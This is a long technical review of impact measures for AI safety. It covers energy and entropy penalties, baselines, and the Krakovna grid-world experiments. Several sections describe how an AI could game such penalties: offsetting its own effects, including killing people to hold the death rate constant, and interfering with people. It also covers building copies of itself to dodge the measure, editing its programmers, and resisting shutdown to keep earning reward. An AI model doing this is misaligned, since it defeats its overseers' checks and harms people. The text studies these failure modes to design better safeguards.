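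Supporters of Wentworth's approach can answer that rivers, towns and people are good summaries too, since knowing that a person is alive helps to predict many other things. If so, an AI might arrive at roughly the same list of variables as we would. The list would be defensible but would have no weights, because the AI could know that "person" and "pebble" are both natural categories without knowing how many displaced pebbles equal one death.

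### The agent's own limits

The designers could also let the AI's own model set the granularity, since the AI can only count differences that its model represents. Nobody would then have to choose the cells. Armstrong and Levinstein already consider the AI's limited foresight helpful.

What an AI's model leaves out depends on its training, which reflects what somebody wanted the system to do. An AI trained to fill reservoirs may track water levels to the millimetre but have no concept of fish, so its model would show no change if a plan killed every fish in the river. Even for things the model does represent, the granularity can be arbitrary. Suppose a model rounds the river's flow down to a multiple of 25 cubic metres per second, and the river normally runs at 49. Plan A reduces the flow to 48 and plan B reduces it to 29, but plan A uses more electricity. All three flows round to 25, so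 neither plan appears to affect the river, and plan A is measured as having the larger impact because of its electricity use.

The grain also changes as the AI learns. Naiff and Goel warn that a refined world model may no longer match human intuitions about which actions have a low impact, and they note that the same happens to people. For a believer, private blasphemy can be a grave act with lasting consequences, but it becomes trivial if that person loses their faith. Naiff and Goel hope for a measure that stays in line with what people care about when the model changes. The agent's limits can't provide one because they change as it learns.

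### Two kinds of neutrality

A measure that is neutral about which changes are good still depends on a choice of which changes count. A total variation (TV) penalty is the same for raising the probability of a low river from 0.40 to 0.60 as for lowering it from 0.60 to 0.40. An angler who wants a full river and a developer who wants to build on its bed could both accept a penalty based on the river's flow, because it treats changes in either direction equally. Someone who cares only about electricity use could not accept it, because it doesn't measure electricity use.

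Most measures in this family are neutral about good and bad, which is easy to achieve, but no measure can be completely neutral about which changes count. The ugly duckling theorem shows that if we treat all properties equally, every pair of different worlds is equally similar, so a measure must favour some differences to rank plans. Natural abstractions might determine which differences to favour without relying on anyone's values, but they do not yet provide weights.

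How much work does neutrality about good and bad save? Suppose people's values were simply a weighted sum of many variables, Σ vᵢxᵢ, where a positive vᵢ means that more of xᵢ is better. A penalty that counts every change according to how much it matters to them would be

R = Σ |vᵢ| |Δxᵢ|.

The designers still need the size of every weight. They are spared only the signs, which amount to one bit for each variable.

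Naiff and Goel give reasons to expect a larger saving, mainly because the weights can be rough. Overestimating an impact makes the AI less useful but not more dangerous. The measure also needs to be accurate mainly for small changes, since for large ones it only has to steer the AI away. And it can include things nobody cares about for their own sake, provided they change when something important does. Their example is the Moon disappearing, which we would call a huge impact because of everything else that would follow.

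A measure can fail if it includes too many unimportant variables. In the reservoir example, some value of μ leads to the pump only if the pump's penalty is below about 90% of the diversion's. The river alone gives penalties of 0.05 for the pump and 0.85 for the diversion. Suppose the penalty adds up the changes, and the designer includes trivial variables that both plans disturb equally, each contributing 0.10. With 70 of them, the penalties are 7.05 and 7.85, and a narrow range of μ still leads to the pump. With 71, no value of μ does. A designer who includes everything to avoid judging what matters can therefore produce a measure that no longer favours the pump.

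## Energy, entropy and moved matter as measures of impact

Designers could avoid choosing variables and weights by measuring impact with a single physical quantity. In the *AGI Safety FAQ / all-dumb-questions-allowed thread*, on LessWrong in 2022, a reader asked about penalising an AI for the additional energy it consumes or the additional entropy it creates. The reader had watched Yudkowsky's Stanford talk, which criticises adding up distances. A physical penalty seemed to the reader harder to get around, because highly destructive acts typically consume a lot of energy.

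### Three quantities

Each of these measures compares the world with the AI on to the world with it off:

- Extra energy is ΔE = E_on − E_off, in joules. A kilowatt-hour is 3.6 million joules.
- Extra entropy production is ΔS = S_on − S_off, in joules per kelvin. Heat Q released into surroundings at absolute temperature T produces entropy Q/T.
- Mass moved is M = Σ mᵢdᵢ, in kilogram-metres, where mᵢ is the mass of object i and dᵢ is the distance between where it ends up and where it would have been with the AI off.

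Physical entropy is closely related to the entropy of a probability distribution, and one bit corresponds to about 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin.

If all of the reservoir pump's 1,000 kWh became heat at 300 K, a warm room temperature, it would produce 12 million joules per kelvin of entropy. The diversion's 1 kWh would produce 12,000. But some of the pump's energy does not become heat. In *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence*, Takahashi and Hayashi equate the energy a system consumes with the sum of the heat it releases, the change in its internal energy, the work it delivers elsewhere and the energy it stores for later. If the pump lifts 10,000 tonnes of water by 18 metres, about half of its electricity is stored in the raised water.

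Ranking the plans by mass moved reverses their order. If the diversion takes 20 cubic metres per second out of the river, it moves 1.7 million tonnes of water in a day, about 170 times as much as the pump.

### The case for a physical total

A joule is the same for a river as for an electric motor, so nobody has to decide how many kilowatt-hours equal a cubic metre per second, or list quantities such as circus prices. Energy also keeps its meaning if the AI switches from a physics of atoms to one of quarks. Arbital also describes a requirement that energy doesn't meet. The distance should apply even to an early system whose world model is made of something like chess moves, so that designers can watch low-impact behaviour during development. A physical total doesn't apply there, because a move on an imagined board has no energy.

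Some enormous changes need a minimum amount of energy that intelligence cannot reduce. Pulling the Earth apart against its own gravity takes about 2 × 10³² joules. Humanity uses about 1.8 × 10¹³ watts, so supplying that energy at the same rate would take some 400 billion years. An AI with a strict energy limit could not do it. Changes that don't add energy, such as letting water run downhill, have no such minimum.

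Totals may also be less sensitive to chaos than detailed states. Chaos changes where storms occur, but it has much less effect on the total sunlight that the Earth absorbs. Energy and entropy benefit from this more than mass moved does. Once chaos has rearranged the air, mass moved reaches the same maximum for every plan, unless designers leave out the atmosphere or compare forecasts.

### A limit on local entropy production

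In *Entropy production partially solves the Strawberry Problem*, a LessWrong post, Fowler turns this idea into a constraint. The problem in the title is Yudkowsky's challenge to get an AI to make two strawberries that are identical at the cellular level without causing anything weird or disruptive. The result is modest, but achieving it takes extreme intelligence. Fowler would require

|σ_on − σ_off| ≤ δ,

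where σ is the predicted entropy production per second in the local region and δ is a margin that the designers choose. The post maintains that this excludes almost all unexpected strategies that involve a lot of optimisation.

A fixed margin resembles the limited "budget" of impact that Amodei and colleagues mentioned as an alternative to a penalty. It needs no scaling factor μ, but it does need a suitable δ. Fowler conjectures that one exists, because economically useful tasks need much less entropy production than an existential disaster does.

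A commenter objected that chaos is the main difficulty for any measure that compares the world with what would have happened otherwise. Fowler replied that the AI needs only a reasonably accurate approximation. The accuracy needed depends on the region. An area 10 km square absorbs about 20 billion watts of sunlight on average. The pump, running for 24 hours, adds 42,000 watts, or about two millionths of that. Clouds alone can change the day's sunlight by billions of watts.

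Comparing forecasts removes chance changes in the weather, but the approximation must still be accurate to about one part in a million to detect the pump. A margin of 1% would be easier to check, but it would allow the AI to run nearly 5,000 pumps. If the designers left out sunlight and counted only machines, they would be choosing variables again.

Fowler also concedes that someone could construct an environment in which the AI's estimate of the no-action case is arbitrarily wrong and the AI behaves arbitrarily badly as a result. He does not count this against the proposal, since such environments exist for every proposal for safe AI.

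### Turning off the stars

In reply to the reader's question in the LessWrong thread, a commenter first objected that an entropy penalty heavy enough to stop an AI from doing bad things would also stop it from doing anything except rushing to turn off the stars. The commenter called this objection funny but interesting.

The Sun, for example, radiates about 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts, some 21 trillion times humanity's energy use. An AI that dimmed it by one trillionth for one second would prevent the release of about 107,000 times as much energy as the pump consumes.

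Measuring from a baseline does not by itself remove the incentive. With R = S_on − S_off, the AI's objective becomes

U = u − μS_on + μS_off.

The AI's plan has no effect on S_off, so the last term is the same for every plan, and the AI ranks its plans exactly as it would without a baseline. What matters is how the penalty treats reductions:

| Penalty R | Producing less entropy than the baseline |
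|---|---|
| S_on | Gains points |
| S_on − S_off | Gains the same points |
| The larger of 0 and S_on − S_off | Gains nothing |
| \|S_on − S_off\| | Costs points |

The commenter suggested giving no bonus for reductions, as in the third row. Fowler's margin is closer to the fourth row, since it also forbids a large fall in entropy production. Either change removes the reward for turning off the stars.

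Both still let a reduction in one place cancel an increase in another. Average energy use is about 2.2 kilowatts per person, or 19,000 kWh a year, so in an energy total one person's death would offset the energy use of nineteen pumps.

### Leverage

The commenter's second objection, which they considered more fatal, was that many policies barely increase entropy but totally rearrange the universe. A small input can have a large effect when something else supplies the energy, as gravity does for the diverted river.

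If R is extra electricity in units of 1,000 kWh, the pump scores 0.90 − μ and the diversion scores 0.99 − 0.001μ. The AI diverts the river for every μ up to 890 and does nothing above that, so it never chooses the pump. A hard limit on R fails in the same way, because any limit that permits the pump also permits the diversion.

The entropy measure can give the diversion a larger impact than the pump if it counts the river's own energy. Falling water turns its energy into heat, so if 20 cubic metres per second no longer fall 10 metres through the region, local heat production drops by about 2 million watts, nearly 50 times what the pump adds. But if the new channel falls the same 10 metres inside the region, heat production doesn't change, even though the old riverbed is just as dry.

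The same applies to other kinds of stored energy. Pressing a button to detonate a bomb takes less than a joule, but a measure that includes the energy released afterwards would register the explosion. But the total energy released is a poor guide to harm. The bomb dropped on Hiroshima released roughly 6 × 10¹³ joules, about as much as humanity now uses every three and a half seconds, mostly for ordinary purposes. A pandemic or a totalitarian regime needs no comparable release of energy.

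Planning takes even less energy. Takahashi and Hayashi put the human brain's power at about 20 watts, and say that large training runs for AI models consume megawatt-hours. A brain therefore uses about 175 kWh in a year, less than a fifth of a megawatt-hour. Someone could spend that year planning a terrorist attack, while a training run that uses many megawatt-hours may produce a harmless translation program.

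These cases count against Fowler's conjecture as a general claim. For one margin to work, even the catastrophe with the lowest score on the measure must score higher than every task we want done. The conjecture might hold for an AI that only grows strawberries, if the disaster we fear is the dismantling of the planet. It looks much less plausible for an AI that also runs pumps or steelworks, if the disasters include engineered diseases and coups.

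### Whose energy counts

Energy is never created or destroyed, so "energy used" is defined only after someone draws a boundary around the AI and specifies which energy flows across it count. Suppose the AI only advises the village engineer, who opens the floodgate by hand. If the boundary contains only the AI's computer, the measure counts even less than 1 kWh for the diversion. The AI then has a reason to get people, or machines outside the boundary, to do its work.

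If the boundary includes everything that follows from the advice, the AI is also penalised for useful work that nobody would call high impact. A recipe that a million households cook once, using 1 kWh each, incurs the same penalty as a thousand pumps. Medical advice that gives one patient ten more years of life adds about 190,000 kWh at average consumption, so an AI that foresaw this would be penalised more for saving the patient than for filling 190 reservoirs.

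Measuring energy use within a boundary can also miss resources prepared outside it. If a lorry delivers a charged battery to the pump, the village's electricity meter shows no increase. Takahashi and Hayashi prove a version of this for information. A block of memory with every bit set to zero enters the boundary from outside. The system copies n unknown bits into it using reversible operations, which can release arbitrarily little heat if run slowly enough. The system gains up to n bits with almost no measured energy use, because the energy needed to blank the memory was used outside the boundary. Counting that preparation restores the usual energy requirement for memory that the system uses repeatedly.

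For control, they recommend reporting the total energy inside the boundary, the extra energy above a declared "null" policy, and the definition of that policy. They aim to compare the efficiency of AI systems, not to limit their impact, but a penalty on extra energy would need the same information.

### How little energy information needs

The usual cost of erasing a bit comes from Landauer's limit. Erasing one bit of memory at temperature T releases at least

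k_B T ln 2

joules of heat on average, where k_B is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. At 300 K this is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so one joule is enough to erase about 3.5 × 10²⁰ bits. If a dam's floodgate has a random 100-bit access code, the minimum cost of erasing and replacing a stored copy of the code is about 3 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules. Real computers use far more than this, but still very little compared with a pump.

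Fowler thinks the limit could be useful for monitoring. If every step of a search erases some information, the heat a computer releases puts an upper bound on how many steps it has taken, whatever hardware it uses. An AI that has used 1 kWh can have erased at most about 1.3 × 10²⁷ bits. If each step erases a million bits, that still allows about 10²¹ steps. As Fowler acknowledges, today's computers are many orders of magnitude less efficient than the limit allows, so the bound would be far too loose to stop a search for a harmful plan. Reversible computing could loosen it further because it erases less information.

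### Measuring directed change

Measuring energy doesn't account for the importance of information, so another approach tries to measure the information an AI puts into the world. *Cognitive Work and AI Safety*, a LessWrong essay that draws on a talk from November 2024, defines cognitive work as directed changes in the world's information content that are unlikely to happen by chance. It compares a trained model's weights to a boulder on a hillside because both are unlikely arrangements that took effort to produce and can do work when released.

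In an example from the author's comments on the essay, someone faces a chemistry question with four equally likely answers, and a model's reply rules out two of them. The person's uncertainty falls from two bits to one, so the model has done one bit of work.

A commenter doubted that anyone could keep track of such work. The commenter argued that physical work is a useful concept because the laws of thermodynamics constrain it, but people can copy an algorithm, and a password can unlock far more optimisation than went into writing it. Training a network on the output of a secure random number generator also takes optimisation but produces a useless model. The author replied that information theory supplies the laws for cognitive work, and that a model does such work only when something connects what it has learned to the question at hand. The author had no mathematical model, but suggested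 that we might infer cognitive work from other measurements, as physicists infer work from heat and internal energy.

Another commenter restated the budget conjecture in these terms, suggesting that an existential threat may require much more cognitive work than useful tasks do. Leverage is a problem here too. If one of the 1,024 valves in a control room diverts the river, telling an operator which one takes ten bits, the same number as answering five four-option chemistry questions from scratch.

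*When bits of optimization imply bits of modeling* gives a theorem about how much information steering requires. It compares policies that depend on the state of the environment with "blind" ones that don't. If a policy reduces uncertainty about the outcome by more than any blind policy could, the extra reduction is at most the mutual information between the policy and the environment. Limiting what an AI knows would therefore limit how far it could outdo a blind policy at steering. But a blind policy can still do damage. For example, an AI that always opens the floodgate makes a low river nearly certain without using any information about the weather.

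### Empowerment per joule

Takahashi and Hayashi combine information and energy in one ratio. Empowerment per joule divides the information that an agent's actions carry about a later state by the expected energy cost of those actions, choosing the action probabilities that make the ratio as large as possible:

η = max over p(a) of I(A; O) / E[c(A)].

Here A is the agent's action, O is what its sensors later show, and c(A) is the energy the action takes. If doing nothing takes no energy, a classical result in information theory shows that the answer is the largest KL divergence per joule between the outcomes of a single action and those of doing nothing.

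In the river example, that divergence is 2.38 nats (3.4 bits) for the diversion and 0.021 nats (0.03 bits) for the pump. The diversion gives 3.4 bits per kilowatt-hour and the pump 0.00003, a ratio of about 115,000 to 1. This measure detects the leverage that the energy penalty misses, but like empowerment, it would also flag a desk lamp's switch.

Using the ratio as a penalty would also reward wasting energy. An AI could cut its score a thousandfold by using 999 kWh to run a heater each time it diverted the river, but the river would lose just as much water.

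Takahashi and Hayashi prefer to report a curve showing how much empowerment is available within each energy limit. In the reservoir example, the AI reaches its full empowerment over the river by diverting it 49% of the time and otherwise doing nothing, which uses an expected 0.49 kWh. Lowering the energy limit would therefore rule out the pump well before it reduced the AI's control over the river.

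## How an agent can lower its penalty by controlling the measured variables

An AI can lower its impact penalty by changing less, or by making extra changes that bring the measured variables closer to the baseline. Offsetting cancels an effect of the AI's own task. Interference stops changes caused by people or nature. Steering to the baseline uses great power to force the world onto the path it would have taken without the AI. These three behaviours change the world itself, unlike tampering with the readings, which only fakes a low impact.

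If an extra action lowers R by r and the task score by k points, the AI takes it whenever μr is greater than k. A designer who raises μ to be cautious therefore strengthens the AI's incentive for all three behaviours.

### Offsetting

Arbital gives the example of an AI that must cure cancer with as little impact as possible. If the AI treats the world's death rate as a quantity to leave unchanged, it may kill enough people to keep the annual total the same. Roughly 60 million people die each year, about 10 million of them from cancer. A cure that saves all of the cancer patients lowers annual deaths by 10 million, and killing 10 million other people brings the total back to 60 million. The killing doesn't reduce the AI's task score, because the task was to cure cancer, not to lower the death rate.

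Lindner and colleagues point out that designers usually reward the states that signal a task is complete and leave out its consequences, even though these are often why they wanted the task done. The penalty then applies to those consequences, and the task score gives the agent no reason to preserve them.

The AI in the village reservoir example can do the same thing. Suppose the designers score the task tomorrow evening and measure R the next morning, by adding the changes in the probabilities of a full reservoir and a low river. Running the pump gives R = 0.80 + 0.05 = 0.85. But the AI could run the pump, collect its score in the evening, and then, if the reservoir is full, empty it onto waste ground with probability 8/9. The reservoir would then be full in the morning with probability 0.90 × 1/9 = 0.10, the same as if the AI had been off. R falls to 0.05 and the task score is still 0.90,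 so the AI prefers this to only running the pump for every μ above zero.

### Interference

An AI has a reason to interfere when the baseline leaves out changes that would have happened anyway. Suppose the river is normal today, and farmers upstream plan to open their irrigation gates tomorrow. This will make the river run low with probability 0.95, whether or not the AI is on. The AI could lock the gates, which would cut the probability to 0.05.

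If the baseline is the river's state today, R is 0.95 when the AI leaves the farmers alone and 0.05 when it locks them out, so the AI gains 0.90μ points by locking the gates. If the baseline is the river's state tomorrow with the AI off, R is zero when the AI leaves the farmers alone, and the AI loses 0.90μ points by locking the gates.

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020) turn this into a general test in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*. They set the task score to zero, leaving only the side-effect term, and check whether any policy scores better than the default one, such as doing nothing. If one does, the agent has an incentive to interfere. Since a penalty can't be negative, a measure passes the test whenever doing nothing has R = 0.

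### Steering to the baseline

When outcomes are partly random, whether doing nothing has R = 0 depends on how the measure compares the two worlds. In the earlier rain example, the two worlds had different weather with probability 0.42, even though the AI did nothing in particular to the weather. If the AI prevents rain, the worlds differ only when it would have rained without the AI, which has probability 0.30. Controlling the weather lowers the penalty from 0.42 to 0.30, and an AI that could also work out what the weather would have been could match it and lower the penalty to zero. If the measure compares forecasts instead, doing nothing has R = 0 and preventing rain has R = 0.30.

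Yudkowsky's objection in *The mathematics of reduced impact* was that an AI would use nanotechnology on a massive scale to cancel out butterfly effects and keep the world as close as possible to its original path. Arbital adds that the AI might edit its programmers to do whatever they would have done if it had never acted, or spread across galaxies to keep everything outside human bodies in its expected state.

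Comparing forecasts removes the incentive to cancel chaotic effects, but not the incentive to cancel effects the AI can predict. In one of Yudkowsky's examples, an AI that only answers questions foresees that its answer will cause a researcher to break up with their partner, so it goes to great lengths to reunite them. The reunion lowers R because it undoes a change that the answer made to the forecast.

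### What Christiano's reply assumes

Christiano answered the nanotechnology objection, described earlier, by arguing that a large enough penalty rules such interventions out, because an AI whose task score lies between 0 and 1 would rather do nothing than accept an expected penalty above 1. The arithmetic is correct, but the argument relies on several assumptions.

One assumption is that doing nothing has no penalty. The commenter wedrifid objected that an AI that switches itself off also changes the world, because its creators will probably build another AI with different restrictions, which the first one can't control. Another commenter replied that the baseline is already a case where a random event replaces the AI's output with a blank. People who receive a blank will react the same way whether the AI or the random event produced it, provided they destroy all traces of the AI's reasoning.

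The reply also assumes that the penalty registers the intervention itself, and not only its final result. As noted earlier, an AI can escape a penalty measured on a single date by restoring the variables in time. Armstrong's answer in the thread was to use the largest deviation at any moment,

R = max over t of R_t,

where R_t is the deviation at time t. Restoring the variables later then gains the AI nothing. A commenter objected that in a hundred million years the world will look very different simply because people used the AI, so the maximum will be large for any useful plan. The commenter suggested weights that shrink exponentially with time, but these would also shrink the penalty for harm that takes centuries to appear.

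Christiano's limit also applies only to a decision the AI makes before it has changed anything. Suppose the AI starts the pump expecting a penalty of 0.05, and an accident raises the penalty to 5. Stopping now leaves it at 5. If R depends on the final state, the AI can gain up to 5 points by taking whatever control it needs to undo the damage. If R is the maximum deviation over time, undoing the damage doesn't lower the penalty, but the AI can now make any further change without raising it, as long as the deviation stays below the level it has already reached.

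The limit of 1 applies to a single task. Arbital describes an AI that paints cars with nanomachines, which also quietly build a weather-control system so that the AI's later tasks will disturb the weather less. An AI that plans for a hundred tasks, each worth up to 1 point, could accept a total penalty of up to 100. It might well accept the penalty for building such a system if the system lowered the penalty on each remaining task.

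### Three baselines

Most research on trained agents uses one of three baselines. Let s_t be the state of the environment at step t, and suppose one of the agent's actions is to do nothing.

- The starting-state baseline is s₀, the state when the agent began.
- The inaction baseline is the state the environment would be in at step t if the agent had done nothing since the beginning.
- The stepwise inaction baseline is the state at step t if the agent had acted as it did up to step t − 1 and then done nothing for one step.

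Armstrong and Levinstein's world with the AI off is a version of the inaction baseline. It differs slightly from the usual version, because an agent that does nothing can still affect its surroundings by being present.

Whoever defines "doing nothing" may also have a reason to choose a definition that lowers the penalty. If the default were that the village's floodgate swings open by itself, diverting the river would appear to have no impact. *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* prices agents' actions for insurance. Its contract fixes the default in advance, so operators cannot see the price and then pick a default that lowers it.

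### The conveyor-belt experiments

Krakovna and colleagues compared the three baselines in the revised text of their 2018 paper, using small grid worlds designed to elicit bad behaviour from an agent. In the Sushi environment, a conveyor belt moves a dish one square after each action, and a hungry person eats the sushi if it reaches the end. The agent earns 50 points for reaching a goal square, and it can get there just as quickly whether or not it knocks the dish off the belt.

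In the Vase environment, a vase breaks if it reaches the end of the belt, and the agent earns 50 points for taking it off. An episode lasts 20 steps, which leaves plenty of time to put the vase back.

The researchers combined each baseline with three measures of deviation. Unreachability is how hard it is to get back to the baseline state. Relative reachability is the average loss of access to all possible states, compared with the baseline. Attainable utility is the change in how well the agent could do on a set of other goals. The agents learned by trial and error over 10,000 episodes, and the researchers averaged the results over 20 runs. A score of 1 meant the desired behaviour and 0 the undesired.

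| Baseline | Sushi: does the agent take the food? | Vase: does the agent put it back to break? |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | Yes, with relative reachability and attainable utility (score 0) | No |
| Inaction | No | Yes, with most versions of the measures (score 0 for several) |
| Stepwise inaction | No | No |

Agents with no penalty scored 0.8 on Sushi and 0.98 on Vase, so the penalties that scored 0 caused the bad behaviour. The researchers tried eight penalty weights between 0.1 and 300 for each combination and kept the best one. A score of 0 therefore means that none of the eight weights fixed the problem.

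With the starting-state baseline, the unreachability penalty did not lead the agent to take the sushi, but only because the agent couldn't return to the starting state whatever it did. The penalty was always at its maximum, so it had no effect on the agent's behavior.

Offsetting occurs in the Vase environment because the vase breaks in the inaction baseline. An agent that saves the vase is then penalized at every remaining step for the difference between an intact vase and a broken one. Putting the vase back ends this penalty, and the agent keeps its 50 points. Some measures that counted only permanent losses avoided the problem because taking a vase off a belt is reversible, so they didn't penalize it. All the versions that counted gains and losses alike, as a value-neutral measure does, produced offsetting with the inaction baseline.

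Stepwise inaction performed well in both environments. Once the vase is off the belt, doing nothing for one step leaves it off, so the agent receives no further penalty. The researchers gave their agents a perfect model of what would happen if they did nothing. An AI in the real world would have to estimate this.

### Delayed effects

By itself, the stepwise baseline misses delayed harm. If an agent drops a vase from a tall building, the vase is still intact one step later. When the vase hits the ground, it would have broken even if the agent had done nothing in the latest step, so the baseline also includes a broken vase.

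The remedy is an inaction rollout, a simulation of what follows if the agent does nothing from some point on. The penalty compares two rollouts, one from the state after the agent's action and the other from the state after doing nothing instead. For a deviation measure D, a penalty on all later differences is

R_t = (1 − γ) Σ γᵏ D(s_{t+k}, s′_{t+k}),

where s and s′ are the two simulated paths, k counts the steps from zero upwards, and γ is a discount factor slightly below 1. If D jumps from 0 to 1 when the vase breaks at step K, and stays there, the sum is γᴷ. With γ = 0.99, a vase that breaks after two steps has a penalty of 0.98, but one that breaks after 500 steps has a penalty of only 0.007. An earlier method compared the rollouts at a single later time, which ignored anything that happened after it.

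Rollouts bring their own problem, which Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues illustrate with an agent that must go to the shop. It has to open the front door, and if it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase inside. Let a broken vase count as 1, ignore discounting, and ignore the door and the agent's own position. The penalties are:

| | Leaves the door open | Closes the door |
|---|---|---|
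| Inaction from the start | 1 | 0 |
| Stepwise with rollouts, counting losses only | 1 | 1 |
| Stepwise with rollouts, counting all changes | 1 | 2 |

With the stepwise baseline, the agent incurs the penalty for the broken vase when it opens the door, because it never closes the door in the rollout. After that, the vase breaks by default, so the agent gains nothing by preventing it. A value-neutral measure even penalizes the agent again for closing the door, since an intact vase now counts as a change. The stepwise baseline therefore removes the incentive to clean up along with the incentive for harmful offsetting. *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures* (Vika Krakovna, 2020) describes the choice of baseline as a trade-off.

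Doing nothing can also be dangerous. If the agent is driving along a winding road, a rollout in which it does nothing ends in a crash. Krakovna and colleagues note that the agent then gets no penalty for spilling coffee in the car, because the crash would have spilled it anyway. A value-neutral measure would also penalize the agent for steering safely round each bend, since that prevents the crash. Lindner and colleagues add that an agent that jumps cannot plan its landing, because the rollout assumes it does nothing once it is in the air.

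A better default for the car might be to follow the road, but such defaults are hard to define without knowing the task. Marklund and colleagues mention a proposal by Kosoy in which the reference is an agent that always hands its decisions to a human, but the proposal uses this reference to measure performance, not impact.

Naiff and Goel consider a compromise in which the agent plans several steps and compares the whole plan with doing nothing over the same period. The agent would then have a reason to close the door behind it, but could still miss effects that appear after the period ends. They argue that undoing recent changes is often good or at least tolerable, but undoing old ones can cause severe harm because people may have made decisions that depend on them. For example, if the villagers have planted crops that need the reservoir, draining it a year later does more damage than never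 filling it.

### A later test

Krakovna and colleagues (2020) return to inaction from the start as the baseline, so that agents have a reason to clean up. Their agent gets a reward for remaining able to do other tasks in the future, instead of a penalty. To prevent interference, it gets full credit if it could do those tasks at least as well as an agent that had done nothing so far. They prove that, in deterministic environments, this removes the incentive to interfere.

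In another test of the reward on Sushi, the agent trained without the comparison to an inactive agent interfered with the dish once per episode, while the agent trained with it never did. A version that estimated the reward with a neural network, which could scale to larger environments, interfered 0.64 times per episode without the comparison and 0.05 times with it. The comparison didn't affect how many side effects the agents caused in the other environments.

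Using inaction from the start as the baseline brings back harmful offsetting. Lindner and colleagues describe a proposed solution, which is to reward the agent for every step that the task stays complete, so that it would lose points by putting the vase back. They see three problems with this. The reward might be high enough to make the agent ignore side effects after the task is complete. Many tasks have no clear point of completion. And an agent that keeps earning points has a reason to prevent people from switching it off.

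The stepwise baseline remains in use. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) uses it because it doesn't penalize a single action repeatedly and gives inaction a penalty of zero. But the paper's penalty covers only negative effects, so it isn't value-neutral.

### Letting the wanted effects through

Designers can also try to remove the wanted effects from the comparison, so that the AI has no reason to cancel them. Armstrong and Levinstein suggest conditioning on the AI's message, O:

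R = max over w of |P(V_w | X, O) − P(V_w | not-X, O)|.

This compares worlds in which the AI sent the message with worlds in which the AI was off and something else sent the same message. The substitute described earlier, which replies if the AI fails to start, chooses its messages at random here, so every message has some probability given not-X. People who act on the message will do the same thing in both worlds, so the message's consequences cancel out. Other effects, such as the AI escaping and taking over a factory, still count toward the penalty.

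However, the method doesn't limit the effects of the message itself. If the message persuades the villagers to divert the river, R is zero, because the same words from the substitute would have persuaded them too. Armstrong and Levinstein accept this and describe the method as a way of confining the risk to the message.

Another proposal is to condition the penalty on a later announcement of success. Suppose the AI recommends one of a thousand stocks, and a random device picks one if the AI is off. A year later, the AI's owners announce whether the chosen stock beat all the others. With the AI off, the chosen stock wins with probability 1/1,000. The penalty compares worlds in which the AI's pick won with worlds in which a random pick won, so it does not penalize the AI for making success more likely, only for making the world unusual in other ways. Manipulating the market to make its stock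 win would incur a penalty, because the market would look different from one in which a random pick won by luck.

The announcement would be a dangerous goal, because an AI told to bring it about could fake it. Armstrong and Levinstein argue that it is safe as a condition, because in the world without the AI nobody is trying to fake it.

In the reservoir example, if the villagers announce tomorrow evening whether the reservoir is full, the penalty then compares only worlds with a full reservoir. This removes the 0.80 that the reservoir added to the pump's penalty, so R falls from 0.85 to 0.05 and the upper limit on μ rises back from 0.94 to 16. The AI also has no reason to empty the reservoir overnight. A reservoir that is full in the evening would normally still be full in the morning, so emptying it eight times out of nine would raise R by 0.89.

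This works only if success without the AI comes about in an ordinary way. Suppose that, with the AI off, only heavy rain could fill the reservoir. Given a full reservoir, the probability that it rained heavily is 1 if the AI was off, but only 0.30 if the pump filled it. This gap of 0.70 gives the AI a reason to seed clouds. The stock example avoids this problem because the only luck is in the random device's choice, not in the state of the market.

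A different method uses two AIs, Alice and Bob, to aim a laser at an asteroid heading for the Earth, with each supplying one coordinate. Alice calculates her impact as if Bob were off. The laser would then miss, so she considers her coordinate harmless and supplies it. Bob reasons the same way about Alice, and the laser hits the asteroid. But if the AIs are robots that can see each other working, each has to act on an assumption it can see is false, and its behaviour becomes unpredictable. *High impact from low impact* also notes that Alice could build a helper that behaves well if Bob is off and wildly if he is on, because her penalty doesn't cover the second case.

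### Exempting the consequences of a task

Designers could instead exempt whatever follows from completing the task. Lindner and colleagues suggest using a causal graph, a diagram with arrows from each event to those it directly affects. The agent must not interfere with anything the goal directly causes, but it may undo its other effects. In the Vase environment, the vase stays intact because the agent took it off the belt, so the agent must leave it alone. If the agent opens the front door only to get to the shop, it may close the door afterwards.

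In Arbital's pink car example, the exemption should cover people noticing the colour but not nanomachines in the paint copying themselves. A causal graph can separate these effects if the goal is "the car is pink". The colour causes people to notice, while the type of paint causes both the colour and the copying, so the copying isn't a consequence of the goal.

But if the designers describe the goal as "the car has a coat of pink paint", a coat of self-copying nanomachines satisfies it, and the exemption covers the disastrous copying because it follows from the goal. The narrower goal can also exempt harm, for instance if a startlingly pink car causes accidents. To exempt the right consequences, designers need to know which ones they would accept, and that is a value judgement.

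The amount of judgement required might be manageable. Arbital suggests that people could approve a short list of further effects, such as cured patients feeling healthier and a larger population using more resources, and penalise everything else. They could also use the impact measure to rank a plan's side effects by size and review the largest before the AI acts. In both cases, the AI may have an incentive to influence what people approve.

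### When another AI would have acted

A comparison with inaction can also fail if something else would have done the same thing. Suppose two AIs are ready to divert the river, and either will do the whole job if the other fails to start. With both on, the river runs low with probability 0.90. Switching off either one leaves the probability at 0.90, so each AI has R = 0, although together they raise the probability by 0.85.

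Armstrong first noticed this problem, and Arbital adds that an AI could create it deliberately. In its first task, the AI builds a backup of itself. This may appear to have little impact, because the two AIs together take the same steps the original would have taken alone. From the next task on, each AI can treat its own impact as low because the other would have done the same thing anyway.

A similar issue arises in definitions of harm. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) distinguishes counterfactual definitions, under which a decision harms someone if they would have been better off without it, from causal definitions, under which it harms them if it is a cause of the harm. If one AI diverts the river while the other stands ready to do the same, the first AI does no harm under the counterfactual definition but may still do harm under a causal one. A penalty based on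 a causal definition would need a rule for deciding what counts as a cause.

Armstrong and Levinstein propose to make each AI indifferent to the others, so that it calculates its impact as if they were off. This solves the backup problem, but it is the same assumption that lets Alice and Bob have a large impact together. The table shows what each AI's penalty would be if it took either one or both of them to divert the river:

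| How each AI calculates R | Either AI is enough | Both AIs are needed |
|---|---|---|
| As if the other AI is on | 0 | 0.85 |
| As if the other AI is off | 0.85 | 0 |

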